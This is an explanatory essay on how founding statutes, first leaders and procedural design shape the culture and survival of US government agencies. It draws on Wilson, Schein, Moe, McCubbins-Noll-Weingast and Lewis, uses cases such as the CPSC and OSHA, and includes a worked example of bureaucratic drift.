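# How founding statutes and first leaders shape the long-run culture of government agencies

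## What laws, leaders and culture do in a government agency

A government agency is an organization that a legislature or an executive sets up to carry out public work, such as delivering mail, inspecting workplaces or paying pensions. Over a few decades, its staff retire, presidents replace its leaders, and Congress adds some duties and removes others. Yet in some agencies, staff still hold much the same idea of good work as their predecessors did and dislike much the same assignments. Scholars and officials often attribute this continuity to the agency's early years, especially to its founding mandate (the purposes, powers and limits in the document that creates it) and its first leaders. They are probably right about some agencies, but the claim is much harder to establish than stories about famous founders make it seem.

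### How an agency comes into being

An organic statute, a law that creates an agency and defines its mission and powers, gives a US agency its strongest legal basis. Congress can use it to specify where the agency sits in the executive branch, how its offices are organized and what its staff may do. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, lists other features that vary between agencies, such as whether a single head or a commission is in charge and whether the law limits the removal of appointees.

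Presidents appoint and supervise agency heads and set priorities within the statute, but they cannot undo the statute alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) describes Richard Nixon's attempt in 1973 to close the Office of Economic Opportunity, an antipoverty agency that Congress had created. Nixon requested no money for the office for the next year, and its head told grantees to start winding down. A federal court stopped the closure because no law gave the agency's head the power to end it.

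For much of the period from 1932 to 1984, presidents could also use a reorganization plan to move or merge existing government units under authority delegated by Congress. Under most versions of this authority, a plan took effect unless one or both houses voted it down. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) counts more than 100 plans. Many were minor, but the Environmental Protection Agency (1970) and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (1978) both began this way. In 1983 the Supreme Court held such legislative vetoes unconstitutional. Congress then required both houses to approve a plan, but the authority lapsed in 1984 before any president had used the new procedure. A bill to revive it, the *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025*, went to the full House in January 2026. Because a plan works on existing units, an agency created this way starts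 out with their staff, their routines and the separate laws they administer.

A president or department head can also create an office by order. Department heads have set up offices that no statute mentions by combining their power to delegate with a "housekeeping" statute that lets them make rules for running their departments. The Secretary of Labor used roughly this method to create the Administrative Review Board, which issues final decisions in whistleblower appeals, and a federal appeals court upheld it. Offices without their own statute are easier to set up and to move. Reorganizations can be short-lived even when Congress explicitly gives a department head the power to make them. The Secretary of Homeland Security moved the Federal Air Marshal Service from one part of the department to another in 2003 and moved it back in 2005.

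When staff do something because an unamended founding statute still requires it, the law explains their conduct without any need to consider culture. But founding documents rarely cover daily work in much detail.

### Why vague goals leave room for founders

In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) built an account of government around the gap between an agency's stated goals and its daily work. Many agencies have goals like the one that Dave Kasten, a policy consultant, highlights in a review of the book: "Promote the long-range security and well-being of the United States." Staff can't deduce from such a goal what to do on a given day, but they still have to do something, and what they settle on becomes the agency's real task.

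Agency culture, in this account, is the set of shared and taught ways in which staff see their main tasks and judge good work. Much of it forms at the bottom. Donald Kettl, in The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), singles out the front-line staff whom Wilson called operators: they define the culture by what they do, how they do it and what they pass on to others. Where staff widely share and endorse one view of the central task, the agency has a mission in Wilson's sense. Plenty of agencies have a culture, or several competing ones, without having a mission. (The sociologist Philip Selznick had earlier written of leaders who infuse an organization with value beyond the technical job at hand, which is a close relative of the same idea.)

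Wilson thought that when the law leaves officials free to choose, they are guided by a desire to keep the workload manageable, the expectations of colleagues and fellow professionals, and their own convictions. Recruits to an established agency learn most of this from their colleagues, but in a new agency everyone has just arrived, so they rely on what they learned in their old profession and last job, and on whatever the first boss insists on. Wilson thought that a strong founding executive could use this period to instill a view of the task in the first generation of operators, who would then pass it on.

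Once staff have settled on a task, they may resist others, even when the new work comes with money. Kasten collects several of Wilson's examples. Staff at the Social Security Administration saw their job as getting checks to older people on time, and they welcomed evening and weekend hours because these served pensioners better. Then Congress added disability benefits, and staff had to judge whether applicants qualified. Deadlines slipped, morale collapsed and quarrels with Congress dragged on. The FBI did not want funds for narcotics work because agents could not "solve" drug trafficking as they could a kidnapping. The Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp program, even though it made up two-thirds of the department's budget. These examples don't fit the assumption, made famous by the economist William Niskanen, that bureaucrats try to maximize their budgets.

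It fits better with a wish for autonomy. Bureaucratic autonomy is an agency's ability to act on its own preferences in ways that politicians and organized interests accept, even if they would have chosen otherwise. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter traces it largely to reputation. Wilson reported that the armed services would accept smaller budgets in return for less oversight from the Pentagon. Kasten concludes from such cases that when government faces an unfamiliar job, such as preparing for threats from superintelligent computer programs, it may do better to found a new agency than to give the job to an old one whose staff will fight it.

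But some of Wilson's examples point to causes other than an agency's founders. Inspectors at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration wrote up clear-cut but minor safety violations more readily than serious health hazards, which are hard to measure. That difficulty is enough to explain the pattern, and it would affect later inspectors the same way no matter who had first run the agency.

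Wilson had been much more doubtful about leaders in an earlier book, *The Investigators* (1978). John DiIulio, a former student, recalls in The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* that Wilson there denied that leaders or reformers could choose and revise at will what an agency does. The two positions are compatible only if first leaders have an opportunity to shape an agency that their successors lack. That is an empirical claim, and the idea of imprinting is the best-known attempt to spell it out.

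### Imprinting

In the 1965 essay "Social Structure and Organizations", the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed that organizations of the same type tend to appear in bursts and to keep features of the period in which their type arose. The evidence was mostly about industries. For example, those that formed before modern office administration still differed in the makeup of their workforces from those that formed later. Stinchcombe reasoned that founders must build with the labor, technology and social arrangements available at the time. The structure may then last because it is still the most efficient one, because tradition and vested interests protect it, or because the organization faces no competitor good enough to displace it. Later writers called this process imprinting. Strictly, an imprint is a feature acquired at an agency's founding that persists after the conditions that produced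 it have changed.

Government agencies look like good candidates for lasting founder effects, since few of them face competitors. Naseer and Heine apply the idea to agencies directly in *Inertia and Public Bureaucracy*. They argue that the first people to hold posts in an organization can fix its internal distribution of power according to their own education, experience and skills, and that this continues to shape how later entrants behave. They attribute persistence to inertia (changing course takes effort and resources), institutionalization (people come to treat a practice as a fact) and vested interests. Their model of how early choices constrain later ones is theoretical, so it shows that the mechanism is coherent but not that it is common.

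The US Post Office is an imperfect example. Wilson's *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* describes how its organization was more or less fixed under President Andrew Jackson, whose Postmaster General, Amos Kendall, wanted to stamp out corruption. Kendall personally signed nearly every important document, arranged his subordinates' duties so that they checked one another, and let the Treasury audit the accounts. Few of his successors had his ability, and the system kept growing, from 27,000 post offices in 1869 to nearly 77,000 in 1901. Only the Postmaster General had authority to answer the many questions sent to Washington, and in practice local offices ran on habit. A later Postmaster General, John Wanamaker, proposed giving power to 26 regional supervisors, but his own assistants were unenthusiastic about losing authority, and Congress rejected the proposal.

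So the structure outlived both its author and its usefulness. But the resistance Wilson describes came from people protecting their positions, and there is no sign that anyone cherished Kendall's values. Kendall also didn't found the Post Office, which was already decades old. The episode is closer to a refounding, in which a later law, crisis or leader resets an agency's powers, staff and mission.

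### How a leader embeds a culture

Stinchcombe's account of imprinting is mainly about periods and conditions. The usual source on what an individual leader does is the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein. In *The Role of the Founder in the Creation of Organizational Culture*, Schein (1983) defines culture as the basic assumptions that a group has developed while coping with its problems, and that have worked well enough for members to teach them to newcomers as the correct way to see things. A founder first gets the group to try a way of working. If members think it works, they adopt it. If it keeps working, they stop noticing that it was a choice and pass it on as simply how things are.

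Schein lists ten ways in which founders and key leaders get their assumptions across. The more explicit ones are:

- formal statements, such as charters, creeds and recruiting materials
- the design of buildings and offices
- deliberate role modeling, teaching and coaching
- rewards, status and the criteria for promotion
- stories and legends about key people and events

The more implicit ones are:

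- what leaders pay attention to, measure and control
- how they react to critical incidents and crises
- how they structure the organization
- its systems and procedures
- the criteria by which they recruit, promote, retire and expel people

Schein observed that the most potent mechanisms for shaping culture are role modeling, attention and reactions to crises. A 2010 version of his list, reproduced in the research supplement *Embedding Mechanisms*, also counts rewards and the choice of people as primary mechanisms, adds resource allocation, and moves structure and procedures down to a supporting role. Charters are never in the top group. Schein says explicitly that culture consists of the assumptions beneath the values a founder writes down, not the written values themselves.

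In one of Schein's cases, for example, "Founder C", who ran a manufacturing company, would excuse poor results but never ignorance of them. The founder publicly reprimanded managers who overran a budget without giving warning, whatever the cause. Staff learned from these outbursts what the company required, and over ten years it hired and kept people who suited the system. This selection matters most if a culture is to outlast its founder, because people chosen for their fit will go on to choose others.

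Two more of Schein's cases show that founders do not always pass their views on to their organizations. "Founder A", a retailer, wanted openness and trust but also favored family members. Some managers responded by forming a counterculture and were more loyal to one another than to the firm, so what a leader leaves behind can be a reaction to the leader. "Founder B" set up several financial companies and handed each to a trusted manager as soon as possible. The companies' cultures varied dramatically with their managers and reflected little of B's own outlook.

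Schein's account of founders may not fully carry over to government. He observed a dozen or more entrepreneurs, with no comparison group, and they had advantages that agency heads lack. They owned their companies, held secure positions and had weak boards. An agency's first head can lose the job at the next election or sooner, hires under civil service rules and answers to both a president and Congress. That is closer to the position of the "professional managers" whom Schein contrasts with founders. Agency staff also learn what works in a different way. A firm's staff can see whether it grows or shrinks, whereas an agency's staff learn from budgets, court rulings, hearings and headlines, which may reward the wrong thing.

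Later leaders can also use Schein's mechanisms. The National Academies' *Enhancing Organizational Performance* (1997) describes a new plant manager who sent employees a memo about management philosophy. The plant manager expected them to judge by actions, and therefore spent time on the shop floor and fired a punitive manager who would not or could not change. Any special power of first leaders must come from being first, which lets them choose the people and routines that their successors inherit.

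### Rival explanations, and how to test them

There are at least three ways an agency's conduct today could closely resemble what its first leader wanted without the leader having caused it.

**The founding coalition chose a leader who already shared its views.** Politicians tend to delegate to people who share their preferences, a pattern Naseer and Heine report as the "ally principle". If the groups that pushed a law through also picked its first administrator, the leader's views and the agency's later conduct may both reflect what those groups wanted, and another appointee from the same shortlist would have done much the same. The principle has exceptions, for instance when politicians prefer someone who disagrees with them but will stand up to interest groups. Such exceptions help separate the leader's influence from the coalition's. The most informative appointments are accidental ones,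 where the first choice declined or died, or where a president picked someone for reasons unrelated to the agency's work. Decisions in which the leader defied the coalition and the defiance lasted are also useful evidence.

**The original conditions continued.** An agency with the same task, statute and organized interests around it may behave the same way for fifty years because its staff keep facing the same pressures. The workplace inspectors above are an example. Testing this explanation requires evidence from times when conditions changed. If conduct shifts soon after Congress amends the statute or a powerful industry declines, the conditions were causing it. An imprint is more likely if the conduct lasts for years after such a change, especially if staff suffer for it. Comparisons also help, for example between two agencies with similar tasks but different beginnings.

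**In hindsight, founders get credit for what their successors did.** Schein lists stories about key people among the mechanisms that embed culture, so staff have a practical use for a good founder legend. A later head who wants to change something may also find it convenient to present the change as a return to the agency's original principles. Writers add their own bias when they pick agencies already known for a strong culture and then look back for its author, because this leaves out founders like Schein's B. Judgments of agencies can also date quickly. Kasten points out that several agencies Wilson praised in 1989, including the FBI and the Army Corps of Engineers, had very different reputations for effectiveness within a decade. To avoid crediting founders wrongly, researchers can check dated hiring records, training manuals, budgets and letters from the first years, which can show whether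 a practice existed under the founder or appeared later.

The ideal test would give several agencies the same statute and task and assign their first leaders at random. Nobody has run it, and in most real cases the law, the leader and the political moment arrived together. A single case can still be quite informative if one of these happened to change without another. Otherwise, a case history can usually show at most that a practice began under the first leader, outlived the conditions that favored it, and was passed on through identifiable people and routines.

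## How founding statutes build political constraints into an agency

Much of a typical founding law covers routine matters, such as who appoints the agency's heads, how long they serve, what evidence staff need before they can act and who may challenge the agency in court. Two theories from the late 1980s treat these provisions as attempts by the people who passed the law to steer the agency after they can no longer give it orders. To the extent that this works, an agency may keep behaving as its founding coalition wished, regardless of what its staff believe or who first led it.

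### Why supporters tie their own agency's hands

The political scientist Terry Moe set out structural choice theory in a 1989 book chapter, "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure". He starts with interest groups because he thinks legislators mostly respond to what organized groups want from an agency's design. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes that quotes the chapter at length, outlines the steps of the argument.

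Suppose first that a group has won a new program and expects no opposition, now or later. The agency's staff will still know much more about the work than the group does, so the group can't write a sensible rule for every decision in advance. Its best option is to have the agency hire professionals, whose behavior is fairly predictable, and to give them a reasonable amount of freedom.

In a democracy, however, the group's opponents may win a later election and take over whatever powers it has created. Moe calls this political uncertainty. To guard against it, the group asks for insulation, meaning features such as fixed terms or independent status that limit later political control. It may also want legislators to write rigid mandates and procedures, keep political appointees few and weak, and make the agency decide cases as a court would. Such an agency is slower and less adaptable than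 its supporters would choose if they expected to stay in power. They accept this because their opponents could also use a flexible agency for their own ends.

The opponents usually have a say too, because the winners need some of their votes. Moe expects the opponents to bargain for an agency that works badly. They ask for rights to take part in its decisions, to appeal and to delay, and for a requirement that staff justify decisions with "objective" assessments of the consequences. So both sides favor elaborate procedure, for opposite reasons. But opponents want appointments and oversight arranged so that future politicians can influence the agency, which supporters want to prevent.

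Presidents then add structures of their own. Voters hold them responsible for the whole government, so they want agencies they can direct from the center. Moe expected fights over structure to continue throughout an agency's life, but thought the choices made at the start normally last longer and matter more than any later ones.

### Two safety agencies

Moe's first case is the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which Congress created in 1972 as an independent agency led by a bipartisan group of commissioners. Consumer groups and manufacturers both influenced the law, and Moe saw the result as a means of political attack and defense that had little to do with making products safer.

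Weingast (1978), a doctoral thesis on regulatory agencies, reports that the commission could choose which products needed a mandatory standard but normally couldn't write the standard itself. It first had to invite outside "offerors" to submit a draft, which it could then accept or reject. It could write its own only if no qualified offeror came forward. Manufacturers could easily afford to be offerors, but most consumer groups couldn't, and the commissioners read the law as allowing them to cover only part of an offeror's costs. Consumers Union, one of the best-funded groups, took on the standard for power lawn mowers and lost a lot of money. In four years the commission issued just two standards under its founding law, for swimming pool slides and architectural glass.

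That record fits Moe's theory, though a new agency with a small budget might have been slow under any design. The commissioners also made things worse through a choice about costs that the statute had left open. The first budget came from officials at the Food and Drug Administration's Bureau of Product Safety, a predecessor of the commission. Each year the commissioners tried to move money between programs, and Congress refused.

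Independent status has proved less durable than Moe's theory might suggest. President Donald Trump removed three of the commissioners in May 2025 (the motoring news site RideApart covered the dispute). Independence protects an agency only while presidents respect it or courts enforce it.

The second case is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety agency discussed in the previous section. Moe argued that unions, fearing hostile administrations, added cumbersome provisions to force the agency to act, while business used the need for compromise to split up its powers. For example, a worker's right to request an inspection helps unions even when the agency's leaders would prefer to do little. The history of the bill broadly supports this argument. MacLaury recounts in *The Job Safety Law of 1970* that President Lyndon Johnson proposed in 1968 to let the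 Secretary of Labor both set and enforce standards for 50 million workers. Unions backed the bill, but the US Chamber of Commerce led a fierce campaign against the Secretary's powers, and the bill never reached a vote. Richard Nixon's 1969 alternative included a separate safety and health board.

The law that Nixon signed in December 1970 divided the work among three bodies. According to the agency's own anniversary history, OSHA sets and enforces standards as part of the Labor Department, a research institute was set up in the health department, and an independent commission hears employers' challenges to enforcement.

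The independent commission is good evidence for Moe's argument, because it took away a power that business did not trust the Labor Department to use. The research institute is weaker evidence. Johnson's bill, which business opposed, already relied on the health department for the science behind new standards. The Labor and health departments had been fighting over the program since 1966, and the Public Health Service had been studying industrial disease since 1914. Some of the structure that looks like sabotage by business may therefore just reflect which offices already existed.

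### Steering an agency without giving it orders

A second theory, known as structure-and-process, puts more weight on agreement within the winning coalition. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, a 1989 article that extends one from 1987, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue that politicians often can't say which policy they will want in ten years, because the facts will change, but do know whose interests they want the agency to serve. So politicians design procedures that give those groups an advantage, a practice scholars call deck-stacking, and leave the agency to work out the details.

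The burden of proof is the simplest example. A company must prove that a new drug is safe before selling it, but under the law of the time, to keep a chemical off the market, a regulator had to prove it was dangerous. When the science is uncertain, the drug rule favors caution and the chemical rule favors the manufacturer, even if equally conscientious officials apply them.

Control over information is a less obvious constraint but may matter as much. According to Weingast's thesis, courts can overturn a decision that lacks substantial evidence in the record. Organized groups submit studies supporting their positions, but unorganized groups mostly don't. An agency with its own researchers can fill the gap, while one without them can safely choose only among the positions that organized groups have documented. A legislature can therefore make an agency depend on industry by giving it a small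 research budget, without ordering it to do so.

Deadlines and petition rights help outsiders set an agency's agenda. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had to act within 120 days on any petition to start a rulemaking, and its first two standards both began with petitions.

McCubbins and colleagues expect such an agency to run on "autopilot". If a favored group's wishes change, it will press for a different policy, and the agency will respond without a new law. If the group disappears, its advantages lapse. The theory therefore predicts that an agency will keep serving the same groups, though its policies may change.

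Someone still has to notice when the agency strays. In 1984, McCubbins and the political scientist Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways of doing this. In police-patrol oversight, legislators and their staff look for problems through hearings, budget reviews and audits, which takes time they would rather spend on other things. In fire-alarm oversight, they make it easy for affected groups to spot problems and complain, and they respond to those complaints.

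In the case of the CPSC's bicycle standard, outside groups successfully raised the alarm. The American manufacturers' trade association had drafted the standard and hidden in it design specifications meant to keep out foreign bicycles. The commission proposed the standard without noticing them. A small but well-organized group of cyclists noticed and protested, and the commission sent the standard back for further study. If the product had not had devoted hobbyists, the specifications might well have become law.

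### A worked example of drift

Fire alarms are useful only if politicians can respond to them, and McCubbins and colleagues' main argument is that they often can't. A simplified version of their model, with one dimension and made-up numbers, shows why.

Suppose that Congress and the president are creating an agency to control pollution, and that possible policies range from 0 (no controls) to 10 (very strict controls). The House's ideal policy is 2, the Senate's is 5 and the president's is 7. Each prefers policies closer to its ideal, and a new law needs the agreement of all three (ignoring veto overrides). Without a law, policy stays at 0. The House's ideal is equally far from 0 and 4, so the House will reject anything above 4. The Senate and the president would like a stricter law but settle for 4.

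The agency's staff prefer 6 and issue rules that set policy at 6. This is bureaucratic drift, an agency's movement away from the policy its founding coalition intended.

| | Ideal policy | Distance from 4 | Distance from 6 | Would vote to return to 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Senate | 5 | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |
| President | 7 | 3 | 1 | No |

The House wants to go back to 4, but the president prefers 6 and vetoes the bill. A compromise at 5 also fails, because the president prefers 6 to that too. The agency can choose any point from 2 to 7 without being overruled, because every move away from such a point makes either the House or the president worse off. The House is now further from its ideal than it was with no law. If its members had foreseen this, they would have voted against creating the agency.

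If the agency went beyond 7, say to 9, all three would want a stricter limit on it, but the new law wouldn't restore the bargain. The president would still reject anything below 5, because 5 is as far from 7 as 9 is, so the new law would end up somewhere between 5 and 7.

A procedural requirement in the original statute could have prevented this. For any rule stricter than 4, the statute could have made the agency show substantial evidence on a public record that the benefits justified the costs, and let affected companies sue. The companies the House cares about would then go to court, and if the agency lacked the evidence, judges would strike down the rule and policy would stay at 4. The House would not need to pass anything, and its veto would now help it, because nobody could remove the evidence requirement without its consent.

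A requirement to announce proposals early would help less. It would give the House and its allies time to organize while policy was still at 4, perhaps to attach a ban to a spending bill that the president needs. But the president could still veto a bill whose only purpose was to stop the rule. Even the evidence requirement only makes drift harder, since staff with strong evidence for 6 can still move policy there. Heavy procedure also has drawbacks. According to Wikisum's notes on a 1995 article by the political scientist Kathleen Bawn, a coalition can reduce its uncertainty about what the agency will do or about which regulation is technically best, but reducing one kind of uncertainty tends to increase the other.

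In the model, the game happens once. McCubbins and colleagues acknowledge that repeated dealings between politicians and agencies can produce more complicated patterns. For example, an agency that expects to need the House's support next year may well stay at 4. McCubbins and colleagues also point out that presidents can fire many agency heads, a remedy that Congress lacks. They think this is why Congress cares more than presidents do about structure and process.

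McCubbins and colleagues use air pollution as their real-world example. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 left the Environmental Protection Agency fairly free in how it made rules. Courts then interpreted the law as requiring the agency to prevent any significant worsening of air that was already clean, which restricted growth in undeveloped areas. McCubbins and colleagues argue that Congress hadn't anticipated this, and that the preferences of the House, the Senate and the president made it impossible to restore the 1970 bargain. Congress could still require a fuller written record and clearer reasons for future rules, and it did so in 1977.

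The sequence fits the model well, but judges caused the drift here, and the procedural remedy relies on judges to enforce it. McCubbins and colleagues concede that elected officials have much less control over the Supreme Court than over agencies.

### When the coalition itself changes

Now suppose an election moves the House from 2 to 6. The Senate is still at 5 and the president at 7, so all three think 4 is too lax. The Senate will accept anything up to 6, and a new law would fall between 5 and 6. This is coalition drift, a change in the preferences of those who hold political power after an agency is founded. The old House's bargain is lost even if the agency's staff have followed the statute perfectly.

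No procedure can prevent this when all three agree, because they can repeal the procedure too. Insulation matters more when the change in power is too small to produce a new statute. Politicians must then work through appointments, budgets and hearings, and fixed terms or independent status can make that harder.

Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle, in a 1989 commentary on McCubbins and colleagues' article, pointed out that protection against one kind of drift can worsen the other. The original House would want to supervise staff closely to stop them from moving policy to 6, using annual budget reviews and agency heads who are easy to replace. After the election, those powers belong to a House that wants 6. If the founders instead insulate the agency from future politicians, staff who also want 6 will control it. Procedures that private groups can enforce in court may avoid some of this trade-off,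 since neither the staff nor the current House controls them, but they still depend on the favored groups staying organized and on the courts cooperating.

Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, argues that moderate insulation from political control can bring policy closer to what most voters want, whereas in Moe's theory insulation seems to hurt everyone except the winning group. Suppose that the typical voter is at 5 on a policy scale and that presidents alternate between 3 and 7. An agency that always obeys the president is always 2 points away from the voter, even though its average position is 5. If the agency's staff are at 5 and it moves only halfway toward each president, it is always 1 point away. The benefit shrinks as the staff's views get further from the voter's, and it disappears if they are extreme enough.

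Officials can also insulate an agency after its founding. Nou's *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review* describes how executive agencies can shield their decisions by making review take more time and effort for the president's staff. An agency's independence decades later may therefore owe a lot to what its officials have done since it was founded.

### Whether the procedures work as intended

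Weingast's thesis includes an early test of whether Congress designed the CPSC to serve manufacturers alone. If it had, the commission should have rejected consumer groups' petitions. Weingast found that by July 1976 it had granted 6 of 16 petitions from industry and 3 of 11 from consumer groups, with a few of each still undecided. Weingast concluded that the process slightly favored producers but was open to both sides, which fits a law that both had helped to write. The numbers are too small to establish even a slight advantage for producers, and they don't show whether the successful petitions were the important ones.

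Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tested deck-stacking more directly and found evidence against it. The test used Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, for which Congress ordered a new schedule of physicians' fees in 1989. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare*, payments under the old system had risen rapidly and often bore little relation to the resources a service required. The reform was broadly meant to shift money from surgeons and other specialists toward general practice.

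The Health Care Financing Administration published a draft fee schedule in mid-1991, took public comments and issued the final version in November. Balla found that the agency was more responsive to physicians who expected fee cuts than to those who stood to gain, whom Congress had wanted to help. This is evidence against the idea that the notice-and-comment process favors the groups Congress wants to help.

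This is evidence against the idea that all administrative procedures stack the deck, but it covers one procedure in one reform. Anyone can submit comments, and agencies across the government use the process, so it is among the least tailored tools a coalition has. The result provides little evidence about burdens of proof or research budgets. Balla also cautions that Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways. A fair test of the theory has to identify the groups Congress favored from the record of the original bill. If researchers can choose those groups after the fact, no result could count against the theory. A defender could explain this result, for example, by arguing, perhaps correctly, that legislators had wanted to limit the harm to the losing groups all along.

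Legal scholars object on different grounds. They usually explain administrative procedure as a way to make agencies fair and well informed, and judges created much of it to protect individual rights. McCubbins and colleagues accept that courts are a major source of procedure and that legislators care about efficiency and rights, but reply that Congress often imposes more procedure than the courts demand and has repeatedly ignored proposals to reduce delay. This shows that legislators see some value in slow procedures, but not that they chose a particular procedure to help a particular group, since a hearing requirement looks much the same whether legislators wanted fairness or an advantage.

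According to Wikisum's summary of a later article, Moe argued that McCubbins and colleagues accurately describe the bargain among the winners but ignore the losers, on whom the majority forces the result. This matters for predicting how long a design will last, because people who had the law forced on them have a reason to attack it from the first day. The worked example has no such losers, since every party gained from the founding law or at least lost nothing.

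It is also unclear how much of an agency's conduct these constraints can explain. Rudalevige (2017) examines why the White House office that reviews draft regulations works, and accepts that structure and process matter but doubts that they fully explain it. Rudalevige cites work by Stuart Shapiro and Debra Borie-Holtz on the "indeterminate effect" of procedural controls, and suggests that an agency's money, personnel, expertise and culture must supplement its formal design.

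## What statistics show about founding design, survival and lasting conduct

A founding design can steer an agency for decades only if both the agency and the design last that long. Moe, like McCubbins and colleagues, largely assumed that they would. Political scientists have since counted how many US agencies survive and studied which founding features go with a long life. Far fewer have measured whether an agency's conduct also lasts.

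### How often agencies end

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the US federal bodies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. About 85% of the 1923 group still existed in 1973. Of the 421 bodies in the study, only 27 had ended.

This method makes government look more durable than it is. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, points out that two snapshots fifty years apart miss any body that began and ended between them, such as the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Entomology and Plant Quarantine, which existed from 1934 to 1953. Kaufman also looked only at bodies inside executive departments. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, add that many of these bodies did the core work of the state, so politicians had less reason to abolish them, and that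 Kaufman readily admitted the bias.

David Lewis instead used the *United States Government Manual* to list the agencies that began between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory, multilateral, educational and research bodies. Of 426 agencies, 251 (59%, although the article prints 62%) had ended by the close of 1997. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) has a slightly revised list of 423 agencies, of which 250 had ended. The median duration was ten years.

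When an agency ends in these data, its work usually continues elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board. Four narcotics agencies ended when the Drug Enforcement Administration began, even though the government was expanding its narcotics work.

Researchers can reasonably disagree about such cases. When the National Archives moved into a larger agency in 1949, it took a slightly different name and gained duties. Lewis treats it as a new agency, while Boin and colleagues treat it as the same one because it kept its head, building and staff. Boin and colleagues' rule is probably better for studying culture, because an agency's habits can survive a change of name but may be lost when nearly everyone who knew them leaves, even if the name stays the same.

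### When the risk is greatest

Researchers measure the risk of an agency ending at each age with the hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that it will end in a given year if it has lasted until then. A count of endings doesn't show when that risk is highest, because fewer agencies remain at each later age. Suppose a government creates 100 agencies, closes 10 in the first year and closes 9 of the remaining 90 in the second. The hazard rate is 10% in both years, although fewer agencies closed in the second.

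The economist Anthony Downs argued that agencies gain allies as they age, which implies that the hazard rate falls from the start. The design theories in the previous section suggest it should rise, because an agency's protectors lose power after its founding. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, predicted that it would rise and then fall. In their model, politicians don't know at first whether a new agency is competent and loyal, and they learn mainly from occasional failures and scandals. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so they wait. The hazard rate starts at zero, climbs as evidence builds up against the worst agencies, and then falls because most of the remaining agencies have good records.

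After removing temporary bodies from Lewis's data, Carpenter and Lewis had 398 agencies, of which 227 had ended. Their main finding is that the hazard rate peaks about five years after an agency's creation, but the exact year is uncertain. The peak falls at either two or five years in a model with a separate estimate for each year, and between five and twelve in two smoother models. In their conclusion, they give twelve as the best estimate. The evidence for an initial rise is also fairly weak. The odds of termination were about twice as high in the fifth year as in the first, but the difference is barely significant at the 10% level.

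The hump remained after Carpenter and Lewis allowed for changes in party control. But they had no data on scandals or failures, so they could not test directly whether young agencies get closed because of bad news.

Whatever its cause, this period of risk makes stories about famous founders even less representative. Many agencies disappear while their first leader is still hiring staff and setting routines, and forceful first leaders may have lost their agencies as often as weak ones did.

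### Founding features that go with survival

Lewis tested five features that make an agency harder for a president to control:

- creation by statute
- exclusion from the president's authority to reorganize agencies
- exemption from normal budget review by the White House's Office of Management and Budget
- fixed terms for the agency's leaders
- limits on how many of its leaders can come from one party

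Agencies tended to last longer if they were outside normal budget review, had fixed terms or were created by statute. In the model, an agency outside normal budget review has close to a 60% chance of surviving fifty years, compared with about 20% for others. An agency with fixed terms has about a 35% chance, compared with about 25% for one without them. Creation by statute adds 20 to 30 percentage points and, by the 2002 article's estimate, roughly halves the hazard rate, which is the risk of termination at any given time. Regulatory agencies had a 48% chance of reaching fifty years, compared with 25% for other agencies. Agencies run by a commission had shorter expected lives unless they also had protections such as fixed terms.

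Some of these estimates are less certain than others. The result for fixed terms barely reaches significance at the 10% level, even on a lenient one-sided test. Only one agency outside reorganization authority ended (the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare), and Lewis advises caution about the estimate for that authority.

Some design features may also have resulted from an agency's long life instead of causing it. Lewis recorded whether an agency was ever outside reorganization authority. Congress exempted independent regulatory agencies from that authority between 1946 and 1949 and again from 1977, so one that began in 1960 could acquire this feature only by surviving until 1977. Some agencies also gained their exemption from budget review after their founding, and the data don't show which ones.

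Lewis's explanation is that insulated agencies stay closer to what Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to abolish them. This is plausible, but Lewis had no measure of agencies' policies to check it against.

There is more direct evidence that later politics affects survival. In Lewis's 2002 article, an agency's hazard rate for termination was about two-thirds higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was founded. The rate was also about twice as high when one party controlled both the White House and Congress as when control was divided. By contrast, divided government at an agency's founding made no detectable difference in the 2004 analysis.

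### The New Deal agencies

The agencies in Lewis's data began at very different times, so it is hard to separate the effects of their design from those of their era. Boin and colleagues reduced this problem by studying 63 federal bodies that began in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, between 1933 and 1936. All of them started during an economic crisis, under a Democratic president and Congress.

Of the 63 New Deal agencies in Boin and colleagues' list, 16 still existed in 2007, including the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other 47 had lasted about 13 years on average, going by the dates in the list. Of those that ended, 83% did so under a Democratic president and Congress, so hostile successors did not close most of them. The Reagan administration, which had promised to cut back the bureaucracy, didn't abolish any.

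The average life spans seem to show that founding design matters a great deal:

| Founding feature | Bodies with it | Average life with it (years) | Average life without it (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding law | 25 | 36.9 | 22.8 |
| Executive or departmental order | 8 | 8.5 | 31.3 |
| Independence from any larger agency | 27 | 35.9 | 22.8 |
| Board or commission in charge | 30 | 33.7 | 23.6 |
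| Place in a cabinet department | 21 | 20.6 | 32.3 |
| Sunset clause (a planned end) | 11 | 21.6 | 29.8 |
| Emergency relief work | 8 | 8.1 | 31.3 |

On average, bodies with a founding law lasted 14 years longer than those without one, and bodies created by order lasted less than nine years. These averages don't show that the legal form caused the difference, but they may still worry anyone who sets up an office without a statute, as some governments have done with AI safety institutes.

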